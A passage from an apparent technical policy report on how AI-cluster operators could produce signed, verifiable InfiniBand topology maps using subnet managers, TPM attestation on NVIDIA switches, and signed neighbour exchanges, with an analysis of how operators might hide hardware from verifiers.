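OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24169* (2026) describes another flaw, with a score of 8.0, that could let a user with few privileges inject code through the plugin management interface. *CVE-2026-24166* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that the session management code contained a fixed cryptographic key, which an attacker could use to extract information.

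The other two require administrator rights, and with either one an administrator could make UFM run commands that it should not accept. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24168* (2026) concerns a network diagnostics interface, and stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Enterprise API command injection (CVE-2026-24167)* (2026) concerns user management. INCIBE rates the diagnostics flaw as medium. Severity scores are lower when an attacker needs administrator rights, which makes sense for a company that trusts its administrators. But for a verifier, the possible attacker is the operator, who already has those rights, so a medium score could understate the risk to a signed map.

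Measurement also can't protect a verifier from a flaw that isn't yet public. For the most serious flaw, stack.watch's *NVIDIA UFM Ent Auth Bypass* (2026) lists 6.23.20-3 as the first safe version on one of UFM's long-term support lines. NVIDIA's appliance notes from March 2026 include that version, so the fix was therefore available about five months before the flaw became public. During that time, a verifier had no public reason to reject older versions, and the hashes of those versions would have matched the approved list.

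*CVE-2024-0130 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes an earlier flaw of this kind in UFM, which could allow data tampering through the management interface.

Four of the five flaws from August are in the web interface, plugins, user accounts and sessions, which a signer doesn't need. The signing machine could run just the subnet manager and a small signing program, with UFM's other functions on a separate machine. NVIDIA's appliance manual describes a setup with external subnet managers, so some separation seems possible. OpenSM can have flaws too, but a verifier would have far less code to examine.

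### The missing link between the manager and the network

All four arrangements provide evidence about the key, the program or the memory, but not about where the HCA's cable goes.

Suppose the operator of the example cluster splits it into two subnets, one with 96 servers and one with 32. An approved manager on the larger subnet would sign a correct map of that subnet's 768 HCAs. The boot measurements and the processor's report would both be valid, but neither would reveal the other 256 HCAs.

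The evidence also does not show that the network is real. In a confidential virtual machine, the host cannot alter the manager's memory, but it normally decides which devices the virtual machine can use, so the replies that reach the manager could come from a test network or from software that imitates a network.

The choice of port also matters, because OpenSM covers only the network on the port it uses. SUSE's guide explains how to run two copies of OpenSM on one server, each on a different port. If the ports led to different subnets, each copy would produce a correct map of its own subnet, and the operator could send one map and withhold the other.

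NVIDIA's *Running UFM Server Software* says UFM will not run if another subnet manager is active on the network. This helps prevent conflicts within a subnet, but UFM cannot detect a manager on a subnet it cannot reach. A change of port can also be legitimate, since the manager can switch to another port on the same machine after a failure, according to NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features History*. Each statement should therefore identify the port in use, and the verifier should ask for an explanation when it changes.

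#### An attested HCA

Giving the verifier evidence that the manager was using a genuine HCA would close part of the gap. The confidential virtual machine would check the card's certificates and firmware measurements, then set up an encrypted connection to it. The manager would accept management packets only through that connection, and the signed statement would include the card's identity. The host could no longer substitute imitation hardware or alter packets on their way to the card.

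Something similar already exists for GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues note that NVIDIA's H100 has dedicated hardware to encrypt its connection to the rest of the server for confidential computing. The TDISP industry standard defines how a confidential virtual machine can check a device and connect to it securely. But no published product appears to use these methods for an HCA that serves a subnet manager. NVIDIA's documented method of checking a card also goes through the server's management controller, so the virtual machine would need a more direct route to the card.

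The verifier would also have to trust the card's firmware. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23299* (2025) describes a flaw in ConnectX and BlueField cards that could let a highly privileged user run arbitrary code. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23262* (2025) describes a flaw that could let someone with local access change a ConnectX card's configuration. An operator has both kinds of access, so the verifier would need to reject firmware released before the fixes.

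Even with a secure card, the cable could lead to a small network or an imitation switch. Boot evidence from the switches would help detect an imitation switch, but a small network of genuine switches would still pass that check.

#### Tests on the physical network

An inspector could check that the map describes the machines in the building by disconnecting a randomly chosen link and asking for a new statement. The operator should not know in advance which link will be chosen. In the example cluster, removing a cable between leaf switch ...a001 and spine switch ...b001 should reduce the map from 2,048 links to 2,047, with that link missing. This would be good evidence that the manager can reach that part of the real network.

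The inspector could also choose servers at random, read the GUIDs of their HCAs and look for them on the signed map. If 32 of the 128 servers were on another subnet, a check of 10 servers would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. If only three servers were missing, the chance would fall to about 22%:

1 − (118/128) × (117/127) × (116/126) ≈ 0.22

Checking ten servers may therefore be enough to detect a large separate network, but not the three-server cluster that would count under the draft treaty. To detect a cluster that small, the inspector would have to check most of the servers. This calculation assumes that the inspector can see every server in the building, and it doesn't cover other sites.

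### Signing when the parties largely trust each other

Host signing is much more useful when the operator has little reason to lie. A cloud company might owe a customer a certain number of connected servers, or an AI developer might report its cluster size under a voluntary agreement. The signature gives the other party a record of what the operator reported and when.

Suppose statement 412 lists 1,024 HCAs, and an auditor later finds 1,100. The operator could claim that an unsigned spreadsheet was a draft or that someone had changed it, but a signature makes those explanations much harder to sustain. The mismatch does not prove that the operator lied, since the extra HCAs might have arrived later, but the next statements should then list them. The hash chain also stops the operator from quietly correcting old entries.

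A contract or a law could penalize false statements. To submit a false map, an employee would have to alter the software or its output and then have the result signed with the operator's key. That is riskier than leaving a few servers out of a report, especially if colleagues could reveal it or an inspection might follow.

If the key is stored in a file, an operator confronted with a false signed statement can claim that someone stole the key. That claim is less believable if the key is in a TPM, because the signer needed access to that particular machine. A TPM key may be enough for many agreements between friendly parties. Measured software would add evidence, but the parties might not want to approve new hashes several times a year.

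Operators could also benefit from the record. UFM has tracked changes to its main configuration files, including the subnet manager's, since version 6.10.0. An operator that signed this history together with the map could show a customer when a partition changed. It could also use the history to find accidental changes or investigate an employee who exceeded their authority.

Starting with ordinary hosts would let both sides test the statement format and agree on how to handle repairs before they pay for stronger hardware. But a regulator might treat a signed statement as a verified one and cut back on inspections. To make this less likely, every statement could specify how the operator protects the key and which parts of the software the evidence covers.

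## Moving the subnet manager into secure-booted switches

A switch is a more restricted computer than a server, and its manufacturer supplies nearly all of its software, so a verifier could learn more about a subnet manager running on a switch than about one running on a server. NVIDIA's older managed switches can run a subnet manager, and its newer ones can produce signed evidence of the software they have started, but no switch appears to offer both. A switch with both features could protect the topology map from tampering after discovery and before signing. The map would still depend on what other devices report and on the operator's settings.

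### Managers on today's switches

A managed switch contains a switching chip, which forwards packets, and a separate management processor, which runs an operating system. The subnet manager runs on the management processor, not in the switching chip's firmware. In a product brief for the QM8700 switch, Mellanox, which NVIDIA later bought, describes the on-board manager as coming with the switch's x86 processor. According to NVIDIA, the newer Q3200-RA has a four-core Intel i3, and NVIDIA's sample output for that model shows about 16 GB of memory. This hardware is roughly a small PC, so secure boot and measured boot can work on it much as they do on a server.

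The manager in MLNX-OS, the operating system of the older switches, is off by default. An administrator turns it on with one command and can set its priority with another. NVIDIA's *Subnet Manager* gives a limit of 2,048 nodes and lists several features that this manager does not support:

- Adaptive routing.
- SHIELD, which lets switches route around a failed link themselves.
- Congestion control, which slows senders when a part of the network is overloaded.
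- SHARP, which lets switches add up the GPUs' corrections as they pass through the network, so that each GPU handles less data.
- Dragonfly+, a layout that connects groups of switches directly to one another.

The example cluster has 1,024 HCAs and 48 switches, so its 1,072 nodes are within the limit. A full two-layer fat tree of 64-port switches would have 2,048 HCAs and 96 switches, slightly over the limit if switches count as nodes. NVIDIA's *QM97XX 1U NDR 400Gbps InfiniBand Switch Systems User Manual* gives a rounder figure of 2,000 nodes for its 64-port switches.

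That limit excludes the clusters that regulators have been most interested in. A cluster needs roughly 100,000 H100s to reach the threshold in the Commerce Department's proposal. With one HCA per GPU, the manager could cover about 2% of those GPUs. It would be better suited to the draft treaty's much lower threshold.

Operators of large AI clusters would also be reluctant to give up SHARP and adaptive routing, which are designed to speed up the kind of traffic that training produces. However, a verifier can more easily check a claim that two groups have no route between them when there is no adaptive routing.

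Some switches cannot host a subnet manager. The QM9700 and QM9701 have one on board, but the QM9790 must be managed externally and has no Ethernet management port or console. This is a minor constraint on a design with one signing manager, which needs only two suitable switches, one for the master and one for a standby. A design in which every switch signs would need far more.

MLNX-OS already supports standby subnet managers on other switches. The switches share their settings over the separate Ethernet management network. NVIDIA requires them all to have the same type of processor and the same MLNX-OS version, so a verifier would need only one list of approved software for the group, although each switch would have its own key.

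### Whether NVOS includes a manager

NVIDIA's 800 Gb/s Quantum-X800 switches run NVOS instead of MLNX-OS. NVIDIA has given conflicting information about whether NVOS includes a subnet manager. NVIDIA listed OpenSM among the features in the first edition of the NVOS manual and in a later edition. But according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Can I install and activate Subnet Manager on NVOS with Q3400-RA XDR*, NVOS does not support a subnet manager, and an 800 Gb/s network needs UFM or a dedicated server.

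The rest of the documentation fits the forum reply better. The InfiniBand part of the manual for version 25.02.6077 has chapters on interfaces, diagnostics and the fabric, but none on running a subnet manager. NVIDIA recorded no additions or removals of subnet manager commands in the manual between January 2025 and February 2026. The commands in NVIDIA's *Fabric Commands* show only the switch's own chips, with their GUIDs and LIDs, whereas a manager would have records of the whole network. NVIDIA also gives every Quantum-X800 switch a dedicated port for UFM, which suggests it expects the manager to run elsewhere.

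The user in the forum thread found an OpenSM package in NVOS's default software source, but it did not work well on a test network of one switch and one adapter. Most likely, NVIDIA does not support the package for running a network. NVIDIA also warns that NVOS supports configuration only through its own command system and that using Linux commands directly may have undefined results. An operator could experiment with OpenSM on such a switch, but a regulator should not rely on it.

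### What an NVOS switch records when it starts

NVOS has much of the evidence a signing manager would need. Secure boot checks the bootloader, the kernel and the kernel modules, and measured boot records hashes in a TPM. The table combines the register descriptions in NVIDIA's *TPM* and *Security* with the reference values in NVIDIA's *TPM Measurements* (2025), which covers NVLink switch trays.

| TPM register | What it records | Reference values from NVIDIA |
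|---|---|---|
| 0 | The UEFI firmware, which runs first | Yes, for switch trays |
| 4 | Two bootloaders (Shim and GRUB) and the kernel | None for switch trays |
| 7 | The secure boot policy, including the certificates that approve code | Yes, for switch trays |
| 10 | Programs and other code loaded later, if the administrator turns this on | A list of approved hashes with each NVOS release |

Register 7 shows whose signatures the switch accepts, so a verifier can tell that the switch would refuse a kernel from an unapproved source. But NVOS lets an administrator go back to an older release, and an old kernel with a known flaw may still have a valid signature. The verifier can detect such a kernel from register 4, which identifies the exact bootloaders and kernel. Without a reference value for register 4, the verifier would have to calculate the expected one from a trusted copy of the release.

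A switch's startup firmware and its operating system, NVOS, can also be from different releases. In October 2025, NVIDIA turned off automatic updates of the startup firmware by default, so an operator may upgrade NVOS and keep the old firmware. A verifier should therefore set a minimum version for each.

#### Programs loaded after startup

Registers 0, 4 and 7 cover nothing that loads after the kernel, and a subnet manager would load well after it. NVIDIA closed part of this gap in version 25.03.0724 by adding IMA, the Linux feature that hashes files as the system loads them. According to NVIDIA, IMA on NVOS measures:

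- Programs when they run, and shared libraries when a program loads them for execution.
- Kernel modules, and firmware that the system loads onto network cards.
- Any replacement kernel that the running system starts directly, with its startup files and command line.

IMA adds each hash to register 10 and to a log. NVIDIA ships a list of authorised hashes with the release, and a signed manifest that contains the hash of that list. The customer has to build the verifier, which makes three comparisons:

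1. It hashes the list and compares the result with the manifest, to confirm that the list came from NVIDIA.
2. It checks the log against register 10 in the TPM's quote, as it would for a server.
3. It looks up each entry of the log in the list. An entry that is missing from the list indicates a program that NVIDIA did not authorise.

The feature has important limits for a signed map because it is off by default and, as NVIDIA's *Security Commands* explains, an administrator can turn it on or off. The change takes effect after a restart. A verifier would notice if the feature was off, because the log would have no entries for the programs that a working switch has to run.

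IMA on NVOS also only records file hashes. Linux can refuse to load a file with an unexpected hash, but NVIDIA leaves that option off to avoid slowing the switch down. An unapproved program can therefore run, and the verifier learns about it from the next quote. The entry stays in the register until the switch restarts.

NVIDIA's list does not include configuration files or anything a program produces, such as a map. If NVIDIA added a subnet manager to NVOS today, IMA would cover the program but not its settings or its map.

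#### Quotes and certificates

According to NVIDIA's *TPM Commands*, an administrator requests a quote by choosing the registers and supplying a nonce of up to 512 bits. The switch can then upload the quote, the boot measurement log and the certificate for the TPM's signing key to another computer.

NVIDIA gives the permitted register numbers as 1 to 30, which leaves out register 0. This is probably an error in the manual, since NVIDIA publishes a reference value for register 0 on its switch trays. If the command does reject register 0, a verifier could use the first entry in the IMA log, which is a combined hash of the early boot registers, typically 0 to 7. The verifier would hash the published value for register 0 together with the values of the other seven, taken from the boot log and a quote, and check that the result matches that entry.

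The switch can hold two certificates for attestation keys. NVIDIA issues one, and the owner can import, display and delete the other using commands added in March 2025. An operator might use its own certificate to recognise its switches without relying on NVIDIA. An outside inspector could also issue the second certificate, naming the switch's GUID and its position in the building. The operator could delete it from the switch, but the inspector would still have a copy.

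#### Evidence that exists only for NVLink switches

NVIDIA's attestation guide describes more evidence for NVLink switch trays, which connect GPUs inside a rack, than the company's manuals do for InfiniBand switches. In a GB200 switch tray, separate security chips report on the firmware of the NVLink switching chips, the management controller and other parts, while the TPM covers the operating system's boot.

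NVIDIA names both kinds of NVOS platform, so the TPM quotes and IMA are available on InfiniBand switches as well. Similar evidence does not seem to be available for the switching chip's firmware. In March 2026, NVIDIA's list of devices with SPDM evidence did not include Quantum chips, the type used in InfiniBand switches. A verifier would therefore have good evidence about the management processor that runs the subnet manager, but much less about the chip that forwards the packets.

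The older MLNX-OS switches lack IMA, which is available only on NVOS, and it is unclear whether they have a TPM. If they don't, no software update could give them a comparable signing key.

### Changes that a signing switch would need

#### A supported manager in the signed release

NVIDIA would first have to include a subnet manager in NVOS. If an administrator installed OpenSM separately, its hash would presumably be missing from NVIDIA's list, and the third comparison would fail. A verifier could approve OpenSM as an exception, but would have to do so again for every new version.

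The manager would also have to handle larger networks than the one in MLNX-OS does. NVIDIA says that a two-layer fat tree of its 144-port Q3400 switches can connect 10,368 network cards, five times the MLNX-OS limit. Such a network has 144 leaf switches and 72 spine switches, and each Q3400 contains four switching chips with a LID each. At one byte per entry, the forwarding tables would take up at least

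(216 × 4) × (10,368 + 216 × 4) ≈ 9.7 million bytes

A processor with 16 GB of memory could hold that many times over. Its four cores would have more difficulty calculating the routes and monitoring the network, particularly when the manager has to recalculate quickly after a failure.

Operators of existing networks might not have to replace every switch. The Q3200 is meant partly to connect new clusters to NVIDIA's previous InfiniBand generations, so an operator with free ports could add two Q3200s to a 400 Gb/s network, one to run the master subnet manager and one to run the standby.

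#### A record of the settings

The switch should add a hash of the manager's configuration to a TPM register of its own before the manager reads the settings, and again whenever they change. Suppose the manager starts with configuration A, an administrator switches to B, and later someone restores A. Starting from an empty register *r*<sub>0</sub>, the values would be

*r*<sub>1</sub> = H(*r*<sub>0</sub> ‖ H(A))
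*r*<sub>2</sub> = H(*r*<sub>1</sub> ‖ H(B))
*r*<sub>3</sub> = H(*r*<sub>2</sub> ‖ H(A))

The final settings match the initial ones, but *r*<sub>3</sub> differs from *r*<sub>1</sub>, so the verifier can detect that something changed in between and request configuration B. A hash by itself in the signed statement would show only the settings at the time of signing.

NVOS makes its configuration fairly easy to hash because it keeps it in one structured form and gives each set of changes a revision number. The switch should hash the applied configuration rather than the saved copy, which may be different because an administrator can apply a change without saving it for the next restart.

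#### A key that works only in an approved state

A TPM can block the use of a key unless certain registers have specified values. The signing key could depend on registers 0, 4 and 7, so that it would stop working if someone booted the switch with a different kernel. Register 10 is a poor choice because its value changes whenever a new program runs and depends on the order in which programs start, so the key would soon lock during normal operation. The verifier should check register 10 in the quote instead.

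Every upgrade changes register 4 and would also lock the key. To allow for upgrades, a TPM can let a key accept any set of register values signed by a chosen authority. The parties would have to agree on that authority. The operator could approve any kernel that secure boot accepts, and a verifier that is slow to approve releases could delay an urgent security update. NVIDIA is a plausible compromise, since it already signs each release.

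#### The map inside the quote

As on a server, the manager can link the map to the boot evidence by hashing the nonce and the statement together. It passes this hash to the NVOS command as the nonce. A SHA-384 hash fits into the 512 bits that the command accepts.

However, that command accepts any value from an administrator, and the quote would look the same whether the value came from the manager or the administrator. A signing switch therefore needs a second key that only the manager's signing program can use. The operating system has to enforce this restriction, because the register values are the same for every program on the switch and so cannot be used to tell programs apart.

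#### Limits on administrators

All of this depends on restricting the administrator, whose NVOS account can currently run any command and gain full control of the underlying Linux system. Someone with that control could use the second key directly or alter the subnet manager's records while it runs. NVOS already supports accounts with narrower roles, but the operator assigns them.

The signed release for a signing switch could not give anyone full Linux access. Administrators would keep a fixed set of commands for partitions, priorities and faults, and the switch would record every command in its signed log. NVIDIA would probably have to offer this as a separate mode, because many customers value direct access when something breaks.

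A new switch can fetch its configuration and run a setup script from the operator's server the first time it starts, so the script would also have to be limited to the same commands. An administrator can erase the whole disk, which should leave the TPM's keys intact but would delete the switch's copy of the log. This is another reason for the verifier to keep the latest statement.

#### Producing a statement

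With these changes, a switch in the position of spine ...b001 in the example cluster could produce a statement as follows:

1. The manager receives a nonce, carries out a heavy sweep and reads the forwarding tables back from the switches.
2. It writes the statement, including its own state as master and the hash of the previous statement.
3. The signing program hashes the nonce and the statement together.
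4. The TPM signs that hash along with registers 0, 4, 7 and 10 and the register for the settings.
5. The switch sends the verifier the statement, the quote, both measurement logs and the certificates.

It is better to run the manager on a spine switch than on a leaf switch, because turning on IMA and installing updates both require restarts. If a restart also interrupts the switching chip, restarting a leaf switch would disconnect 32 HCAs, while restarting a spine would remove 64 of the 1,024 leaf-to-spine links and leave the whole cluster connected through the other 15 spines.

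### What the move would fix

The table compares a TPM-equipped server running measured software with a switch that has all of the changes above.

| Problem | Manager on the operator's server | Manager in a signing switch |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the signing key | The TPM prevents it | The TPM prevents it |
| Someone replaces the manager program | Measurements reveal it, if the verifier keeps its own list of approved hashes current | Measurements reveal it, and NVIDIA supplies the list |
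| An administrator edits the map before signing | Possible | Possible only through a flaw in the switch's software |
| An administrator changes the settings | Often leaves no measurement | Allowed, with a record |
| The manager scans an imitation network | Possible | Harder, because the manager runs in a real switch |
| Devices report false information | Possible | Possible |
| Part of the cluster is on another subnet | The map omits it | The map omits it |
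| Another manager takes over | Possible | Possible, but harder if the switch keeps the M_Keys secret |
| Someone tampers with the hardware | Possible | Possible |
| The verifier has to trust suppliers | Several | Mainly NVIDIA |

The third row has the largest improvement. This improvement is achievable because almost all routine work on a switch fits into a fixed set of commands, and an operator loses little by giving up the rest.

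Secure boot is also easier to enforce if signing depends on it. On a UFM appliance, an administrator can turn secure boot off, and NVIDIA gives instructions for checking that it is off. On a signing switch, turning it off would change register 7 and lock the key.

Maintaining the approved hashes would also take less work, because the list that comes with each NVOS release covers the switch's whole operating system, whereas a server's list has to combine files from several suppliers. A switch would not need fewer approvals, since NVIDIA lists eight updates to the NVOS manual from January 2025 to February 2026, about as many as UFM had over a similar period.

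The switch would still contain a lot of code that a signer does not need. NVOS is a version of Debian Linux with a web programming interface, remote monitoring services and several ways to log in through other servers. A flaw in any of these could let someone bypass the restrictions on administrators.

### What it would leave

#### Other devices and other subnets

A false GUID or device type would enter the map unchanged, as it would if the manager ran on a server. The manager would have better information only about its own switch, whose switching chip it can query without crossing a cable. With evidence for that chip's firmware, a verifier could be fairly sure of one switch out of the 48 in the example, and the management processor could sign the chip's GUID together with its own identity.

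Moving the subnet manager into the switches also does not reveal a second subnet, which newer switches make easier to create. Since early 2026, NVOS has let an operator divide one switch into up to four subnets and assign each port to one of them, as NVIDIA's *IB Router Commands* describes. Turning this on resets the switch's configuration and restarts it, but moving a port to another subnet afterward takes one command and only briefly interrupts the link. Because the division between subnets on these switches is partly a software setting, it is weaker evidence of separation than two sets of cables.

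A signing switch could help the verifier notice missing maps by listing the subnets it belongs to. NVOS shows a separate GUID for each chip on each subnet, so a Q3400 with four chips and four subnets would have 16 GUIDs. If a statement came with a map of one subnet and a list of four, the verifier would know to ask for the other three maps. The list would not reveal a network with no connection to the signing switch.

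#### The operator's settings

The operator would still choose the settings that an approved manager applies. For example, MLNX-OS has a command that turns off partitioning for the whole subnet. According to NVIDIA, this removes all partitions from the network but leaves their definitions marked as enabled. A verifier who read only the definitions would wrongly think that two groups were separate. The statement should therefore include the partition tables from the ports.

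Link speeds raise a similar problem. According to NVIDIA's documentation, an administrator can use the MLNX-OS manager to limit switch ports to speeds as low as 10 Gb/s over four lanes. The map would correctly show a slow link, but another command could make the same cable and ports run much faster. For a bandwidth cap, the statement should give each port's highest supported speed as well as its current speed.

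Recording every change helps with both problems, as long as the rule specifies which changes are acceptable. Otherwise, the verifier would have a complete list of the operator's decisions but no basis for objecting to any of them.

#### Another manager

The signing switch remains master only while no other manager outranks it. The operator could run a higher-priority manager on a server, perhaps for a legitimate reason such as testing UFM. The switch would then become a standby, and its records of LIDs and routes could soon be out of date. If the signed log recorded every handover, the verifier could see when the switch's statements stopped describing the network's configuration.

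The switch could also resist a takeover. If it generated the M_Keys itself and never revealed them, another manager could not reconfigure protected devices while that protection lasted. The standby switch would need the same keys. If both switches failed, the operator might have to reset every protected device to regain control of the network. Many operators would therefore want a recovery copy of the keys, which a third party could hold.

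#### Physical access

The operator has physical access to the switch. NVIDIA describes the TPM in its switch trays as discrete, meaning a separate chip. It receives measurements from the processor over a connection on the circuit board, and a verifier has to assume that nobody has tampered with that connection. The subnet manager's memory is also unencrypted in this design, so a confidential virtual machine would better protect it from outside attacks.

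An inspector would need to seal and periodically examine only the two switches that run the master and standby subnet managers, and could install cameras that cover both. Protecting every device that reports to those switches would be a far larger task.

#### Dependence on NVIDIA

NVIDIA would make the switch, write the subnet manager, sign the operating system, publish the approved hashes and issue the certificate for the signing key. In many clusters it would also make the GPUs and network cards. A mistake at NVIDIA, or the theft of one of its signing keys, could therefore undermine several pieces of evidence at once, and a verifier comparing them might find no contradiction.

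The owner's certificate reduces this dependence only slightly, because it can confirm which switch signed but not what software the switch was running. If NVIDIA gave it access, an independent laboratory could examine the source code and rebuild the release to check that its hashes match the published ones. That would matter most under an international agreement, where one government might suspect that another could compel NVIDIA to sign a modified release.

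## Letting each switch sign its own links

The subnet manager can also stay on the operator's server while each switch signs a statement about its own ports. A verifier would compare these statements with the manager's map, so editing the map alone would no longer deceive the verifier. This approach suits NVIDIA's 800 Gb/s switches, which can produce boot evidence but do not appear to include a supported manager. Lenovo Press' product guide *NVIDIA Quantum InfiniBand Switches* (2026) lists both models as requiring an external manager. The main obstacle is that an InfiniBand switch has no proof of which device is at the other end of a cable.

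### What a switch could sign

*OSPF with Digital Signatures* (Murphy, 1997) proposed a similar scheme for internet routers. In the OSPF protocol, each router describes its own links and the other routers pass the description on. Under the proposal, each router would sign its own description and the signature would stay attached, so a subverted router along the way could not alter the description without invalidating the signature. In an InfiniBand cluster, the operator's server could likewise collect and forward the switches' signed statements without being able to change them undetected, though it could withhold some.

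A switch's statement would list the state, width and speed of each port, along with the switch's current forwarding table. The manager's copy of that table can be out of date, so a table signed by the switch is better evidence of how it forwards packets.

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) provides a model for the evidence about the switch, since it describes how to attest routers, switches and firewalls. Each device has a TPM with two keys, one to prove its identity and one to sign quotes. The manufacturer issues a certificate for each key, and both certificates contain the device's serial number. A verifier can therefore detect a compromised switch that proves its own identity but passes on a quote from a healthy one.

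The procedure covers the software a device has started but not its connectivity. The quote key is restricted, so it can't sign a list of links directly. Instead, the switch would put a hash of the list in the quote, just as a switch running the manager would include a hash of its map.

NVOS would need a new program to produce the list, because the TPM registers documented by NVIDIA contain no port or link data. The program would get its information from the switching chip, and the verifier still could not check that chip's firmware.

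### Why a switch cannot name its neighbour

In standard InfiniBand, the subnet manager works out which ports a cable joins. The switches forward its queries and the replies, but a switch's own port record has no field for the neighbour's GUID.

The switch's management processor could send the same query to its neighbour, but the reply would come with no more proof than the one the manager receives. A neighbour with its M_Key at protection level 2 would also ignore a query without the right key.

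NVIDIA's node-to-node keys, or N2N_Keys, probably can't independently confirm the manager's map of the network. They protect the messages that devices send each other without involving the manager, which are used for adaptive routing and for warnings about failed links. Each link has its own key, so two switches with the same key should be neighbours. But the manager sets the keys, presumably using that same map to decide which ports should share one.

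Like M_Keys, N2N_Keys are access tokens, so a switch cannot use them to sign a statement for an outsider. Murphy noted a related limit in routers, where keys shared between neighbours protect the messages those neighbours exchange but do not authenticate data that other routers pass along.

### A signed exchange between neighbours

Fedorkow and colleagues outline a version in which two routers challenge each other, each acting as both attester and verifier. They suggest sending the challenges over existing link protocols such as 802.1X or LLDP, but don't give details. These are Ethernet protocols, so InfiniBand would need a new type of management packet. NVIDIA's manual for InfiniBand switches has a chapter on LLDP, but it most likely covers the Ethernet management ports.

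*Trusted Path Routing* (Voit, 2020) is the closest published design. Neighbouring devices exchange "Stamped Passports", which record a verifier's judgement of each device. A link joins the trusted topology only if the device meets a minimum standard, and sensitive traffic stays on those links. The design assumes that every network device supports TPM attestation and that a routing protocol connects them. Birkholz, Voit and colleagues (2025) last revised the proposal in July 2025, and it has since expired without becoming a standard.

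A topology statement requires less of the switches. Routers that judge each other have to store reference values, policies and trusted certificates for their neighbours. If switches only collect signatures, the verifier can do all the checking. One round could work like this:

1. The verifier sends the same nonce *N* to every switch over the Ethernet management network.
2. For each active port *p*, switch *a* generates its own nonce *n* and sends *N*, *n*, its GUID and the port number out of that port. The packet travels only one hop.
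3. The neighbour, *b*, notes the port *q* where the packet arrived and returns a signature made with its identity key:

   *s* = Sign(key<sub>b</sub>, *N* ‖ *n* ‖ *a* ‖ *p* ‖ *b* ‖ *q*)

4. Switch *a* adds the reply to its record for port *p*. When it has a record for every port, it signs the whole statement.

Each nonce *n* leaves the switch through only one port, so a device that signs it must have received something sent through that port. The reply includes both GUIDs and both port numbers, so no one can reuse it for another link.

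In the example cluster, the two directions of the 1,024 leaf-to-spine links would require 2,048 signed replies. Each reply would take three packet exchanges, as for a signing HCA, for a total of 6,144. That is nearly as many as the 7,200 queries in a heavy sweep, but each exchange crosses only one cable, so no link carries more than six. Signing could take longer than the exchanges, because each spine switch has to sign 64 replies and TPMs are slow.

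A version that takes less computation needs only one signature per switch. Each switch sends a different random number out of every port, records the number that arrives on each port, and lists all these numbers by port in its signed statement. If ...a001 sent a number out of port 33 and ...b001 received the same number on port 1, the verifier has evidence that a cable joins those ports. The switches never need to check or store a neighbour's signature.

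As with a signing HCA, another device could still relay the messages in either version. The exchange might also reveal the leaf switch's identity to cloud customers who have root access to the servers. Fedorkow and colleagues warn against a similar disclosure, that of a router's peers to unauthorised neighbours. The HCA's firmware should therefore handle the exchange without passing the details to the server.

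### Merging the statements

The verifier next has to combine the statements into one map. Let *R*(*a*, *p*) = (*b*, *q*) mean that device *a* has signed a record saying its port *p* connects to port *q* on device *b*. The verifier accepts a link if

*R*(*a*, *p*) = (*b*, *q*) and *R*(*b*, *q*) = (*a*, *p*)

and the two records give the same state, width and speed. The full procedure is:

1. Check each statement's certificates, quote, nonce and signature. Treat a switch whose statement fails as one that has not signed.
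2. For each active port, look for a signed record from the other end of the link.
3. If both ends have signed and agree, accept the link.
4. If only one end has signed, flag the link.
5. If both ends have signed but disagree, reject the link and request new statements from both devices.
6. Compare the result with the manager's map, and compare each switch's forwarding table with the one the manager reported.

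For example, ...a001 might report that its port 33 leads to port 1 on ...b001, while ...b001 reports that its port 1 leads to ...a002. The verifier would reject the link even if the manager's map matched one of the two reports.

For a claim that certain devices are present, the verifier should count only accepted links. For a claim that nothing else is connected or that bandwidth stays under a cap, it should treat flagged and rejected links as real until someone explains them. Otherwise, an operator who wanted a cluster to look smaller would benefit from contradictory statements.

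The 48 switches in the example produce 3,072 port records. Of these, 2,048 describe both ends of the 1,024 leaf-to-spine links, so the verifier can accept all of those links. The other 1,024 records describe only the switch end of each host link. The leaf switch can report that something is connected to a port and how fast the link is, but the HCA's GUID still comes from the manager's map, so the verifier has to flag all 1,024 host links.

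If the HCAs signed too, there would be 1,072 signers and 4,096 records, enough to cover both ends of every link. NVIDIA's BlueField-3 and its ConnectX-7 and newer cards already have keys for proving their identity, but they would need new firmware for the exchange. Flags would also become more useful. When every host link is flagged, an inspector has no reason to choose one over another, but if 1,023 HCAs sign and one does not, the inspector knows which port to visit.

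The final comparison can reveal gaps in the manager's map. Suppose the map omits one leaf switch and its 32 HCAs. Each of the 16 spine switches would still report two active ports leading to the missing switch, so the verifier would find 32 links that are not on the map.

NVIDIA uses a similar sequence inside one type of server. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, a verification tool checks the evidence from each GPU, then the evidence from each NVSwitch (the chips that connect the GPUs), and then whether they are connected as expected. This mode works only on air-cooled Hopper servers with eight GPUs and four NVSwitches (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). It is a useful precedent for checking devices before topology, but it covers only 12 devices in a fixed layout. The example cluster has 1,072 devices on a network that its operator can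 rewire.

### Compared with a single signer

If only one machine signs the map, anyone who compromises it can remove anything from the map. The table shows how many switches would have to sign false statements if every switch signed and the operator had already edited the manager's map.

| What the evidence would omit | Single signer | Every switch signs |
|---|---|---|
| One HCA | The signing machine | 1 leaf switch |
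| One leaf-to-spine link | The signing machine | The 2 switches it joins |
| One server with 8 HCAs | The signing machine | 8 leaf switches |
| A block of 32 servers | The signing machine | The same 8 leaf switches |

Signatures from HCAs would not change these numbers, because a hidden HCA could just not sign. The last two rows are equal because the same eight leaf switches serve every server in a block, so hiding 256 GPUs would take no more compromised switches than hiding eight GPUs.

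The table also overstates how much harder deception would become, because the operator administers all the switches and they probably run the same software. An exploit that works on one would probably work on the other seven. The number of switches matters more if each one requires physical tampering. O'Gara and colleagues similarly argue that if compromising a device is expensive, a scheme that fails after a few compromises is much cheaper to defeat than one that fails only when every device is compromised. A claim that two groups are separate is especially fragile, because one unreported link could connect them and hiding it would require compromising only two switches.

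Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if someone moves a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device, a verifier may be unable to tell that device from an authentic one. An inspector would therefore have to seal 48 switches instead of two, and the limits on administrators would have to apply to all 48.

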